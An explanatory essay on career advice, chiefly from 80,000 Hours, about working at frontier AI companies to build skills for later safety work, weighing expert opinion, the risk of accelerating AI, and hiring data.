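# Taking a job at a frontier AI company to build skills for later safety work: the advice, how it changed, and the evidence

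## What is career capital, and why seek it at a frontier AI company?

Career capital is the stock of skills, connections, credentials, savings and character that lets a person do more good later in a career. Since at least 2018, some career advisers have told people worried about the risks of artificial intelligence that they can build career capital at a frontier AI company. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models and are often called labs. The difficulty with this advice is that people who take it work for the companies whose products they fear, in the hope that what they learn there will make them more useful in preventing a catastrophe later.

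The best-known source of the advice is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career guidance to people who want to do good through their work.

### 80,000 Hours and its funders

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 as a student society in Oxford. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years (80,000 Hours, *Why read this guide?*). The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do as much good as possible with their time and money. According to a Hoover Institution biography of Todd, it has over 50 staff, reaches 4 million people a year and has seen more than 3,000 people switch to careers with more impact, though that last number depends heavily on what counts as a switch.

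80,000 Hours' career reviews describe paths it considers high-impact. Its job board lists openings at other organisations, and its advisers offer free one-to-one calls to compare options and make introductions. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career review most relevant here, links to current openings at those companies and offers a call with an adviser, so some readers hear 80,000 Hours' views on AI companies from a person who can also introduce them to an employer. *Annual review December 2017* (2017) already described a process of "upgrading" engaged readers into priority careers through articles, then individual advice, then introductions. Staff counted 50 career changes that year that scored 10 on their own scale, up from 19 the year before. AI safety and other AI jobs come first in the list of destinations in the summary posted as *80,000 Hours annual review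 released*.

The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours* puts its donations at over $20 million up to 2025. Coefficient Giving has a tie to Anthropic through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She used to work at OpenAI and owns equity in both companies. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a footnote to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles. In *Our new series on building skills* (2024), its staff also say that talks with Karnofsky and his post on aptitudes partly inspired their focus on skills. None of this proves that the tie has biased the advice, and the same career review warns readers away from most jobs at these companies unless they trust the leadership. But it is a reason to look for other evidence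 when 80,000 Hours compares Anthropic with its rivals.

### What counts as career capital

The term "career capital" comes from outside effective altruism. Cal Newport popularised it in his book *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, according to the forum post *My notes from So Good They Can't Ignore You by Cal Newport*. Newport thinks passion is a poor guide to a career and that people do better to become very good at something in demand. 80,000 Hours kept the emphasis on skill. On its topic page *Career capital*, it names four components (skills, connections, credentials and money) and values them for the good they may allow a person to do later.

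*Career capital* (Todd, 2021) used the same four components. By February 2024, 80,000 Hours listed five: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway, its word for savings. Unlike the other four, character is something a job can easily reduce.

80,000 Hours gives career capital so much weight for two reasons. First, Todd thinks that people usually achieve little in their earliest jobs and, in most fields, do their most productive work between the ages of 40 and 50, so career capital built early can be used for a long time. Second, 80,000 Hours holds that a small number of positions do far more good than the rest and that career capital is one of the main ways into them, so someone who neglects it may give up a lot of later impact for a little now. The first reason depends on having a long career ahead. The forum's encyclopedia entry, *Career capital*, treats the value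 of career capital as roughly proportional to the working years that remain.

*Should young EAs really focus on career capital?* objects that skills, contacts, credentials and money are different kinds of capital, with no obvious common measure. A job at a frontier AI company can increase some kinds and reduce others. 80,000 Hours rates such jobs among the best ways to gain capital specific to AI. Employees learn on the most advanced systems, meet many of the people who will most influence how AI develops, gain an impressive line on a CV and earn a great deal. But some safety work happens in governments and at independent evaluators, which may be wary of former employees, especially those who still hold shares, so the credential can count against them there. Employees also pick up their colleagues' opinions, which is a risk to character. A person can leave the job with more skills, contacts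 and money, and perhaps a better credential, but with worse character, which determines how they use the rest.

### From consulting firms to AI labs

Before 80,000 Hours began pointing people towards AI companies, it favoured transferable career capital, such as management skills or widely recognised achievements, which is useful almost anywhere. It later favoured specialist career capital, meaning knowledge of one global problem and contacts among the people working on it. In a text reposted by the jobs site Impactpool, 80,000 Hours says that specialist capital prepares people for fewer paths but is often necessary for the most valuable ones.

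The change was slow to reach readers. The older career guide, which 80,000 Hours (2023) still hosted years later, treats failing to build "flexible" career capital as a mistake. The annual review of December 2017 took nearly the opposite view, and 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* includes an entry from that review headed "People misunderstand our views on career capital". A year later, in an appendix to its next review, 80,000 Hours admitted that it still had not updated its writing on the subject. Effective altruist organisations also caused confusion at the time by telling people that the movement was short of talent. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how recent graduates who still needed somewhere to learn on-the-job skills applied for jobs in the movement, failed to get them and lost heart.

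The fullest correction is 80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*, which looks back on seven years of advising and so probably dates from around 2019. 80,000 Hours blamed its old guide for the popularity of consulting among its readers, and guessed that someone with an offer from a top firm had a 65% chance or better of finding something superior. One of the alternatives was to work at a top AI company, "including in certain non-technical roles", for similar benefits with more relevance to AI. Nothing in that entry warns about speeding AI up. Elsewhere in the article AI companies serve as a benchmark for good career capital, against which jobs at nonprofits look weak. (In 80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting*, the forum copy, the phrase is "AI lab".)

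Much of that article's case against consulting could also be made against AI companies. 80,000 Hours argued that consultants learn real skills in the wrong setting: they study the IT systems of Japanese banks, or how to run very large organisations, when the work that needs doing is in small ones. A prestigious corporate job may also make people more likely to give up on doing good altogether. Most of the people 80,000 Hours had advised who took such jobs and came back did not seem to have gained more useful skills or risen faster than those who had aimed at impact throughout. This is an impression from advising, without numbers, but it is rough evidence against the general plan of training in industry first.

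The most detailed early advice on joining AI companies is a November 2018 interview, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), which presented two engineers as examples to copy. Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning doctorate at Stanford and spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He took a list of 50 important papers in deep reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), read one or two a day and rebuilt a handful of the results in code, sometimes working 12 hours a day. He got the job without finishing the doctorate, which might have taken six years. Catherine Olsson had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience for OpenAI and then moved to Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind. She advised listeners to take the smallest concrete step they could towards machine learning, and thought that even ordinary software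 engineering at an organisation that does machine learning would teach them something. 80,000 Hours published her written guide to the same transition that month.

Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team directly, and Olsson was working on why image classifiers make errors that no human would make, so the interview should not be read as advice to do harmful work for the sake of training. Both found that, at least for them, a company could teach the trade faster than a university. 80,000 Hours built on that claim in what it later said about AI companies and career capital.

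### Capabilities work and safety work

Whether a job is worth taking for the training depends partly on the work it involves. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful or brings more powerful systems sooner. Safety work is research, engineering, security or policy work aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Designing a more efficient way to train a very large model is clearly capabilities work, and protecting a finished model from thieves is fairly clearly safety work, but a lot of work falls between the two.

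Ziegler's own project is a good example. His team wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but found it hard to write a rule that scored backflips correctly. So they showed a person two clips at a time and asked which was better. After a few hundred comparisons, the system had learned what the person wanted. In 2018 the team was extending this idea to language. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later made language models much easier to direct. 80,000 Hours now uses it to show how the categories overlap, because most people regard it as a safety technique, yet it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models do what people ask, which leads more people to use and invest in them.

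Experts disagree about whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. 80,000 Hours put the question to 22 people known to hold a range of views, and published the 11 replies it received in *Anonymous advice*. Expert 8 thought the distinction between safety and capabilities work was too fuzzy to guide most individual decisions, and pointed out that even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Expert 6 worried more narrowly about work that removes bottlenecks on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of task), such as making the training of large models more efficient. In this expert's view, training a language model to be helpful makes it more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world. Expert 9 agreed that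 the categories overlap, but thought that promising safety research often advances capabilities, while capabilities research helps safety rarely and by accident. Expert 5 warned about "paper-thin excuses" concerning the distant safety benefits of capabilities work.

Eleven replies from a hand-picked group cannot settle the question. But if Expert 9 is right about the asymmetry, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a capabilities job is really a safety job. The job title and the company's reputation are not enough evidence, because companies that talk a lot about safety may have large teams working on capabilities, as Expert 9 also noted.

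### Join, learn, move

This advice led to what can be called the learn-then-leave strategy, in which a person joins a frontier AI company, learns there for some years, and then moves to safety work elsewhere. Expert 1 comes close to recommending it. In their view, someone early in their career who can get a technical job at a lab, and would enjoy it more than the alternatives, should probably take it, because the good from building their abilities is likely to outweigh the harm from a junior employee's contribution to capabilities. Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about safety researchers who spend part of their careers inside the labs and part outside.

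People often confuse building career capital with two other reasons to join. Some go to do safety work inside the company, where they have better models, more computing power and close colleagues in the same field. Their work can be useful from the first month, and they have no need to leave. Others hope to influence the company, by arguing for caution or by rising to a position where they make the decisions. That usually requires staying, which conflicts with a plan to learn and move on. 80,000 Hours thinks some internal safety jobs are among the most valuable anywhere, but advises against making influence a main reason to join. A decision may involve all three motives, but they need separate assessment, because someone who joined to learn and then finds reasons to stay has changed plans and should recognize that.

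The plan to build skills at a frontier AI company and then leave for safety work works only if the skills transfer, the person does leave, the later good outweighs the harm done in the meantime, and enough time remains to use what they learned.

How well skills learned at a lab transfer depends on the job and on the kind of safety work someone does later. Expert 1 singled out fundraising for a lab, and publicity that builds excitement about its results, as jobs that advance capabilities and teach little of use in safety work. Olsson argued that "AI safety" is not one field, since research on decision theory has almost nothing in common with training a system from human feedback, and that a lab is a good place to learn only the latter.

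Pay, promotion and value drift (a change in a person's aims caused by surroundings or incentives rather than by arguments they would have accepted beforehand) all make it harder to leave a frontier AI company. The main concern about harm is acceleration, which means shortening the time until transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) and so leaving less time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the reply that one more employee changes little in such a large field, but is wary of it because people can use that sort of reasoning to justify unethical actions.

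Of these conditions, opinion has changed most about time. 80,000 Hours still thought in February 2024 that whether to do a doctorate in machine learning did not depend much on timelines, meaning estimates of how long transformative AI will take to arrive. By May 2026, Todd was arguing that AI could automate AI research within a few years, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's write-up of an interview with him. The summary of 80,000 Hours' current career guide lists both failing to build career capital and waiting too long to have an impact as common mistakes.

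Taking a lab job to build skills is worth it when p × q × r × V is greater than H. V is the extra good the person does later because of the job, compared with what they would have done after learning somewhere else, and H is the harm they do in the meantime. The probability that the skills transfer is p, the probability that the person leaves is q, and the probability that enough time remains is r. If each probability is 70%, an invented number, the product is about 0.34, so V has to be almost three times as large as H. The probabilities are not really independent, since someone who stays longer probably learns more but has less time left and may find it harder to leave. Work that brings transformative AI closer adds to H and also lowers r, the chance that the person will have time to make up for it.

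## What did 80,000 Hours advise in 2023?

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a career review of working at a leading AI lab, an early version of what is now *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thought a lab job was the best option for some readers, but that some of these jobs might be very harmful. Its staff called the review a medium-depth investigation. They had surveyed people with expertise twice and looked closely at one or more of their main uncertainties. They warned that the review probably still had gaps because so many considerations were in dispute.

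80,000 Hours was much less hesitant about career capital. It listed lab jobs among the best and most robust ways to gain career capital specific to AI. It also saw them as a chance to reduce risks directly and to shape a lab's governance, security and standards. The drawbacks it named were fierce competition for places, the risk of helping to build harmful systems, and the stress of having to keep checking whether one's own job was doing harm.

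### Why a lab counted as good training

80,000 Hours argued that people learn a lot about getting things done in a high-performing team, and that the top AI labs were growing fast, had excellent reputations and employed many people worth knowing. By this reasoning, any employer with these strengths would offer good training, even if it did not work on an especially pressing problem. Lab employees would also gain knowledge and contacts specific to AI and, in some roles, technical skills that would be much harder to learn elsewhere.

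For people early in their careers, 80,000 Hours thought this was probably the biggest effect of the job, generally more important than the direct effect of the work. Its staff reasoned that someone just starting out will probably not have much impact, good or bad. This is the closest the review comes to endorsing the learn-then-leave strategy. But it is a general observation about junior staff, not based on evidence from the labs, and it does not apply to people in mid-career. An experienced engineer can speed up a lab's work from the first month and probably has less to learn there, so the harm is larger and the benefit smaller.

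The staff told readers to compare a lab with other places to train. Someone aiming at technical safety research might do better with a doctorate, depending on their longer-term plans and how well each option suited them. The review contained no figures comparing how former lab employees and people who trained elsewhere had fared, so its high rating for labs reflected a judgement of how good they looked as workplaces.

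Character was the exception, as experts had warned 80,000 Hours that employees may come to care less about safety because the people around them do. The staff agreed that readers should take this into account, but gave it less weight because they had the impression that the leading labs were becoming more concerned about the risks. If the labs were not becoming more concerned, or stopped doing so later, the warning deserved full weight.

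80,000 Hours thought new employees were unlikely to change many decisions, but could still be part of a company's "conscience" and could complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. It advised them to spend almost all their working time doing the job well, because criticism is more persuasive from a high performer. It also warned that arguing badly for caution can make the whole case for it look weak. Doing the job well suits someone who took it to learn, but in a capabilities job it also means producing more capabilities work.

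### Which lab?

80,000 Hours thought that a leading lab that was also careful could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. Such a lab could use early, safe AI systems for safety research and security, and could study models more advanced than any available outside. It could test its own systems for danger and warn others about what it found, set an example to rivals or even buy them, and lobby governments for useful rules. But a careless or unlucky lab could generate hype, draw incautious companies into the field, make neglect of security seem normal and, in the worst case, build the system that causes the catastrophe. To do good, a lab had to walk what 80,000 Hours called a tightrope, continuing to develop powerful AI and perhaps even staying in the lead, while still putting enough effort into reducing the risks.

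In 2023, 80,000 Hours judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "reasonably inclined towards safety". It thought any or all of them might be getting the balance right, but it was not sure, and it declined to say which of these companies people should or should not work for. The people it consulted had strong opinions about which was best but disagreed with one another. It considered Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA and many startups worth considering too, but guessed that they were worse choices for most readers because they had no teams working on existential safety (preventing disasters that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

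When 80,000 Hours posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the choice of lab seemed important, especially for an engineer considering capabilities work to build skills. Such an engineer, the commenter said, should ask what those skills would be for. The commenter urged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated. The organization replied that it had no confident view to offer, but that even a good list of considerations would help people.

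The commenter had a point. The main restriction on which jobs to take depended on how much the reader trusted the lab, which 80,000 Hours itself thought was hard to judge from outside. Someone with two weeks to answer a job offer was in a worse position to judge than staff who had been surveying experts.

### Would the work do harm?

All else equal, 80,000 Hours preferred slower progress on AI capabilities. It thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive within the next few decades and that, as a rule of thumb, less time to prepare means more risk.

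It then gave several reasons why some capabilities work might still help. People have a poor record of predicting which research will matter for safety, so work that looks like pure capabilities may prove useful later. Faster progress by the existing labs could keep less cautious ones from entering the field. Some work makes models more useful without making them more dangerous, and people could use those models to reduce risk. Slowing research could also create a hardware overhang, in which the supply of computing power keeps growing and a later advance can immediately use far more of it. Progress would then be fastest just as systems became dangerous, and researchers would have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe.

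80,000 Hours did not think these reasons outweighed the rule of thumb. It concluded that advancing capabilities broadly is probably harmful, but that many individual capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could even do good. Both can be true if a small share of the jobs does most of the harm, or if junior employees add so little to progress that other effects of their jobs matter more. 80,000 Hours seems to have mainly meant the first explanation, since it stressed that capabilities research varies and named the kinds it thought worst.

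In a separate article, 80,000 Hours had also asked whether taking a job that causes serious harm might be wrong even when the person expects it to do more good than harm overall. 80,000 Hours thought it was very unclear how capabilities jobs fit that article's framework. One complication was that a careful leading lab might be needed to prevent a catastrophe, and many moral views treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. 80,000 Hours guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend potentially harmful capabilities jobs, but said it could easily change its mind.

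### The conditions

80,000 Hours told readers to stay out of certain positions unless they felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good:

- technical work that makes the training of very large models more efficient, whether through better architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model as it learns), lower-precision arithmetic or better hardware;
- marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, which it guessed tend to add to hype and acceleration and so are somewhat likely to be harmful.

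It also thought that some people should probably not work at a lab at all:

- those who cannot follow tight security practices;
- those who are not prepared, financially or psychologically, to leave if leaving starts to look right;
- those who are more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure.

80,000 Hours advised building up at least 6 to 12 months of savings, as it did for people in any career. It advised those who joined a company to keep in touch with the safety community, so that their opinions did not drift merely because of the people around them. A researcher or engineer might do this by spending some working time with a safety-focused research group. 80,000 Hours also wanted people to discuss a job with others before accepting it, to think about who would see their results and have access to the models they built, and to speak up when the company did something that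 made them uncomfortable. Finally, it advised them to be ready to switch jobs, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still move to one more exclusively focused on doing good and whether their recent decisions had made such a move harder.

These are sensible conditions, but most of them rely on the employee's own judgement, which the job may change. People who give way easily to social pressure often do not know it, and someone whose views have drifted will probably feel that they have learned something. Savings of 6 to 12 months cover a gap between jobs, but not a permanent drop in pay. 80,000 Hours also asked only that people be able to leave. It did not suggest when to leave or which skills to learn before leaving, so someone could follow all of this advice and stay at the lab for twenty years.

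### Eleven anonymous replies

80,000 Hours based parts of the review on *Anonymous advice*, a collection of replies about jobs that advance capabilities. It had asked the 22 people it thought best informed, knowing that they disagreed, and received 11 replies. It published these in full with minor edits, and they range from a single sentence to short essays.

Experts 1, 4, 8 and 10 were open to capabilities jobs as a way to build skills. Expert 1 advised applicants to ask about the lab's safety team first, because a fair share of employees can shift their work towards safety. Expert 1 would probably have answered differently if highly confident that advancing capabilities was extremely bad. Expert 4 thought the considerations on each side were about equally strong and warned against confidence in any answer. If forced to advise a stranger, Expert 4 would favour a capabilities job for someone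 who kept friends who worry about AI risk and kept reading about it, and oppose it otherwise. For someone who mainly wanted to lobby inside the company, Expert 4 favoured very senior jobs and opposed junior ones.

Expert 8 said that AI safety keeps expanding to include topics that once seemed remote from it. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, was on the fringe a few years earlier and had since become a respected long-term bet. Expert 8 therefore wanted people worried about AI risk to train in many parts of machine learning, including some that look like capabilities work, and thought that one more researcher would hardly speed the field up. Expert 10 thought effective altruists worried too much about speeding up capabilities, since one engineer usually adds little and benefits such as career capital can easily outweigh that small effect.

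Four others, Experts 2, 6, 7 and 11, approved conditionally. Expert 2 defended areas of safety research that are closely tied to capabilities, such as amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help train and supervise more capable systems. This argument supports mixed research but has little to do with taking a job for the training. Expert 6 told people to avoid work on the main bottlenecks to more general AI, even if they would learn from it, unless it had a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards. Expert 6 also told students not to worry, saying that the vast majority of student projects end up mattering very little. Expert 7, in a one-sentence reply, accepted capabilities research that had a large benefit of some other kind but advised scepticism by default.

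Expert 11 had the most unusual condition. This expert thought the risk from AI depends mostly on whether the first few labs to build transformative AI can deal with one another and the public in good faith, so capabilities work at a large lab is worthwhile if the employee improves those relations enough. Expert 11 would count it as a significant contribution if an employee, without deceiving anyone, lowered by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it after getting transformative AI first. A tenth of that effect might be too little to justify the job. Expert 11 also thought that people who couldn't judge whether they were having such an effect should probably not do capabilities research anywhere. A new engineer seems unlikely to meet this standard, so Expert 11's approval of lab jobs probably covers few of the people 80,000 Hours was writing for.

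Experts 3, 5 and 9 were against capabilities work. Expert 3 thought that its direct effect, bringing disaster closer, outweighs every side benefit. In Expert 3's example, humanity survives for 5 years after inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but 10 years with one. Researchers could do half the work in those 5 years, but the other half would take 10 years before the invention, and bringing AGI forward would use up that time. Expert 9 added that AI is a small field in which a few very talented people produce much of the progress, so when one of them chooses safety over capabilities, safety research speeds up and dangerous systems arrive later. Expert 9 called it extremely irresponsible to speed up supposedly friendly labs so that they reach AGI first.

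Even these three did not rule out every job in AI. Expert 3 could accept capabilities research by a team that focused on making AI safe and kept its results strictly private. Expert 5 objected most to publishing advances, releasing models and making the industry look exciting or profitable. He or she advised people to find a company that did none of these things and did not push the frontier. Someone who followed this advice could still learn machine learning on the job, though at a less impressive employer.

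80,000 Hours chose people because they disagreed, and half of those it asked did not reply, so the split of four, four and three is not a reliable measure of how common each view was. It thought the 11 replies reasonably represented the range of views in the larger group, which it could judge because it knew who everyone was. The replies were anonymous to readers, who could not tell which experts worked at a lab or owned shares in one, although anonymity may have made the replies franker. The grouping is also a matter of judgement, and Expert 4 could just as well go in the middle group. The replies were also months old by June 2023, since Expert 11 wrote about GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, as a future model.

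The replies show that well-informed people disagreed, and why. Several of the experts who were open to capabilities jobs agreed with the opponents that speeding up AI is bad, but disagreed about how much one person speeds it up and how much that person's later work would be worth. None of the 11 offered data on what happened to people who had taken such jobs.

Many of the review's conditions came from these replies, some almost word for word. Expert 6 named the kinds of training-efficiency work to avoid, and the warning about fundraising resembles Expert 1's reply. Expert 4 raised the fear of changing one's mind without ever hearing a good argument. Expert 10 suggested that employees could act as a company's conscience and advised staying able to switch jobs. All four accepted capabilities jobs, at least on conditions. So people comfortable with such jobs had judged these precautions sufficient,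 and 80,000 Hours had no evidence that they worked.

### Karnofsky's advice to wait

Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Coefficient Giving, had given different advice four months before the review. In a piece on his blog, Cold Takes, about jobs that could help with "the most important century", he warned readers against rushing into one of these jobs when it was a mediocre fit. He thought it was better, if necessary, to stay out of AI-related work while building skills and waiting for a great fit. The podcast directory Chartable dates the piece to 10 February 2023.

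Karnofsky's list included jobs at AI companies. One advantage he gave was that employees learn about AI and may be able to move to something else later. But he called jobs there outside safety and security debatable, and thought it reasonable to believe that they do more harm than good.

Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours differed, mostly in emphasis, over where people should learn. 80,000 Hours counted labs among the best places to gain career capital specific to AI, though it thought the best choice depended on the person and might be a doctorate. Karnofsky thought people could prepare elsewhere. His clearest example was information security, because newcomers can find mentors among the many security specialists outside AI. Someone who learns security at a bank doesn't speed up AI, but they learn less about it and may wait years for the right opening.

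By early 2024, Karnofsky saw a good number of promising jobs at well-developed organisations, many of them suitable for people who knew little about AI risk or even about AI. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, he recalled that about two years earlier he had found it hard to point to concrete openings. This change weakened the case for training at a lab first, because the lab now had to be better training than a safety job in which a beginner was already doing useful work, rather than just better than waiting for one.

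### The text in May 2024

80,000 Hours barely changed its advice for most of a year. On 9 May 2024, its page *Should you work at a leading AI company?* had the same verdict and arguments as the version on the forum, and the same lists of roles to avoid and people who should stay away. The main difference was that "company" had replaced "lab" in most places. This was apparently done with find-and-replace, since one sentence began with a lower-case "companies" and "lab" remained in several passages, including the one on career capital for people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours still described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as seeming "reasonably inclined towards safety" as of 2023. In May 2024 it decided to update the review because the events of the past year had made it more concerned about people working for these companies.

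## When does the learning outweigh the harm of speeding AI up?

The case for taking a capabilities job to learn depends on the claim that one person speeds AI up very little. Expert 8 estimated the size of this effect in the replies that 80,000 Hours published, and 80,000 Hours later quoted the calculation in a footnote to its career review.

### One more person in 6,000

Expert 8 noted that about 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so one more person would increase their number by 1/6,000. Companies already had billions of dollars' worth of incentives to advance capabilities, regardless of what a few worried newcomers did. Those newcomers might bring ideas from other fields into AI safety, come to lead a new area of it, or end up well placed to influence AI companies. Expert 8 thought these benefits were likely to be much larger than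 the harm, but gave no figure for them.

An estimate of the safety field's size strengthens the argument. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on AI safety could fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. Suppose there are 300, and that progress in each field is proportional to the number of people in it. One person's year of capabilities work then brings AI forward by about an hour and a half, while a year of safety work by the same person brings safety research forward by about 29 hours.

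On these figures, three years at a lab speed AI up by less than five hours. The larger loss is the safety work the person did not do in those three years, worth more than three and a half days of progress. So even if Expert 8 is right about the harm, the training still has to make up for that loss.

Expert 8 also believed that shortening timelines today harms safety little compared with how much it helps to be in a better position when the critical period comes. Expert 1 thought a lot depended on how the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month compares with the good of bringing alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) forward by a month. Neither expert estimated this ratio. If losing an hour is 20 times as bad as an hour of safety progress is good, a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety work does good.

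### Conference authors and lab engineers

The figure of 6,000 is probably too high for this purpose. Many NeurIPS authors are students, theorists or people who apply machine learning to other sciences, and Expert 6 thought most academic work in the field had little to do with the main obstacles to AGI. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways. If the number is 1,000, one person's year of work brings AI forward by almost nine hours.

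People also differ greatly in how much they contribute, as Expert 9 stressed. Someone who contributes ten times as much as an average colleague would bring AI forward by more than three days a year. That person would probably also do unusually good safety research, so the balance of harm and good may hardly change. The balance is worse for people whose talent is specific to something like training large models efficiently.

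A small share of a very large harm can still be serious. Suppose, to invent another number, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone rises by one percentage point for each year sooner that transformative AI arrives. Someone who brings it forward by 1/6,000 of a year then adds a 1 in 600,000 chance of that catastrophe, or about 13,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. The good done by safety work is on the same scale, so this is not a reason to refuse every lab job. But the claim that one person makes almost no difference doesn't justify taking such a job, because the same reasoning implies that one safety researcher makes almost no difference either.

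Expert 8 limited the argument to individuals and said it did not apply to big actors such as labs and funders. An adviser with millions of readers is closer to a big actor. If 100 people follow the same advice, the harm and the good both grow, but the harm may grow more, because a small safety field can absorb only so many newcomers at once, while a well-funded lab may be able to use them all. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, taking a harmful job also makes it more acceptable for others to do the same, especially when the person has a large public platform. The people who follow that example may have no plan to do safety work afterwards.

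### Which jobs speed AI up?

Estimating harm by headcount assumes that all capabilities work is equally harmful. Expert 6 instead asks whether the work removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI. An engineer who finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power has removed part of a bottleneck, and the method can be used for every later model. Adapting a finished model to search legal documents does little or nothing to remove one.

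The legal tool may still speed AI up indirectly. If it sells well, investors may put more money into larger models, or other companies may start working on the bottlenecks. Expert 6 wanted people to consider these effects, whether the work helps alignment researchers, and who will see the results. Keeping a discovery private can prevent much of the harm, but it can leak, and alignment researchers elsewhere can't use it. Even work on a bottleneck speeds AI up less if it suits only today's hardware or if several other teams are doing nearly the same thing.

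80,000 Hours drew a similar distinction in its August 2024 revision. It thought that training larger models on more data probably did most to bring transformative AI closer, and that fine-tuning finished models and building applications did less, except that good products attract investment. This distinction has become harder to apply. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that several of Anthropic's openings are for people to build environments in which models learn new capabilities by reinforcement learning. Companies normally do this after the main training run, so someone who takes a job in "post-training" may be working directly on what the next model can do.

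Denain and Hutcheson collected the companies' listings in early March 2026. By then, most openings looked very different from the engineering jobs that Experts 1 and 8 had in mind:

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

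OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 openings in all. Only about 50 were in research, presumably including some safety work. Shares of openings may differ a lot from shares of staff, and a single listing can lead to ten hires or none. Still, someone who applies for whatever is open is more likely to end up in sales than in research.

Commercial jobs are a poor fit for the learn-then-leave strategy. Someone who helps banks install a chatbot learns how companies use AI, which could be useful in policy work, but learns little about making a model safe. They also bring in revenue that pays for the next model. In 2024, 80,000 Hours extended its warning about marketing and fundraising to sales, operations and human resources. The case for learning at a lab is therefore strongest for a small share of the jobs.

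Speeding up one company may also speed up its rivals, because they race to keep pace or because ideas leak. But companies compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so one company's gains can slow the others. 80,000 Hours mentions both effects without saying which is larger.

### Could faster progress be safer?

Some people argue that speeding AI up now could reduce the danger later. Their main reason is the fear of a hardware overhang, in which computing power piles up during a slowdown and then makes later progress dangerously fast.

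Expert 6 described a similar "spending overhang". Companies that already spend heavily on large models have less room to increase their spending suddenly when AGI is near. The world would then have longer with systems just short of AGI, which would draw attention to alignment, make experiments more useful and give institutions time to adapt. But Expert 6 saw limits to this argument. Spending more on large models probably involves some work on bottlenecks, much alignment research does not need the most capable models, and the alignment community is growing anyway, so it could use extra years before AGI.

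The hardware overhang argument assumes that chips will keep accumulating whatever AI companies do. Critics reply that the companies' own orders are a large part of why manufacturers make so many. OpenAI has argued that developing and releasing AI quickly gives society more time to adapt, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large ventures to increase the supply of computing power. 80,000 Hours thought this cast doubt on Altman's sincerity but did not refute the argument. If chips are accumulating too fast, improving algorithms sooner may help, but designing better chips cannot, so the argument does not support taking any of OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development.

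In the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Mowshowitz for the best case for going faster. Mowshowitz gave some weight to overhang. He added that races between labs are very harmful, so it could be better for a leading lab that understands the risks to get far ahead and then use its lead to be careful. He also thought some advocates of speed contradict themselves by saying both that safety research cannot progress until models improve and that it is already progressing well. These claims could both be true if the research has progressed because models improved, which is roughly what Wiblin had suggested. But faster progress would then help only if researchers learn about the dangers more quickly than the dangers grow. Expert 3 doubted that they would, because some safety problems need years of sequential work, whatever model is available.

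Wiblin also said that, as he understood it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would welcome a slowdown across the whole industry but was unsure that slowing down a little in one place would make much difference. For someone considering a lab job, this is a better argument than overhang, because they need only believe that their own work speeds AI up very little, not that speeding it up is safer.

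### Would someone else do the same work?

When a candidate turns down a job, the lab will usually hire someone else. If that person would do the work equally well, turning down the job does not make AI arrive any later. This replaceability argument applies especially well to the learn-then-leave strategy, because the replacement would do the same harm but probably would not use the training for safety work afterwards.

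80,000 Hours does not find the argument that someone else would take the job anyway very strong. Hiring is imperfect, but a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do better work than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so each extra recruit adds to the total amount of work. It also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. If the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do it, even if somebody else will.

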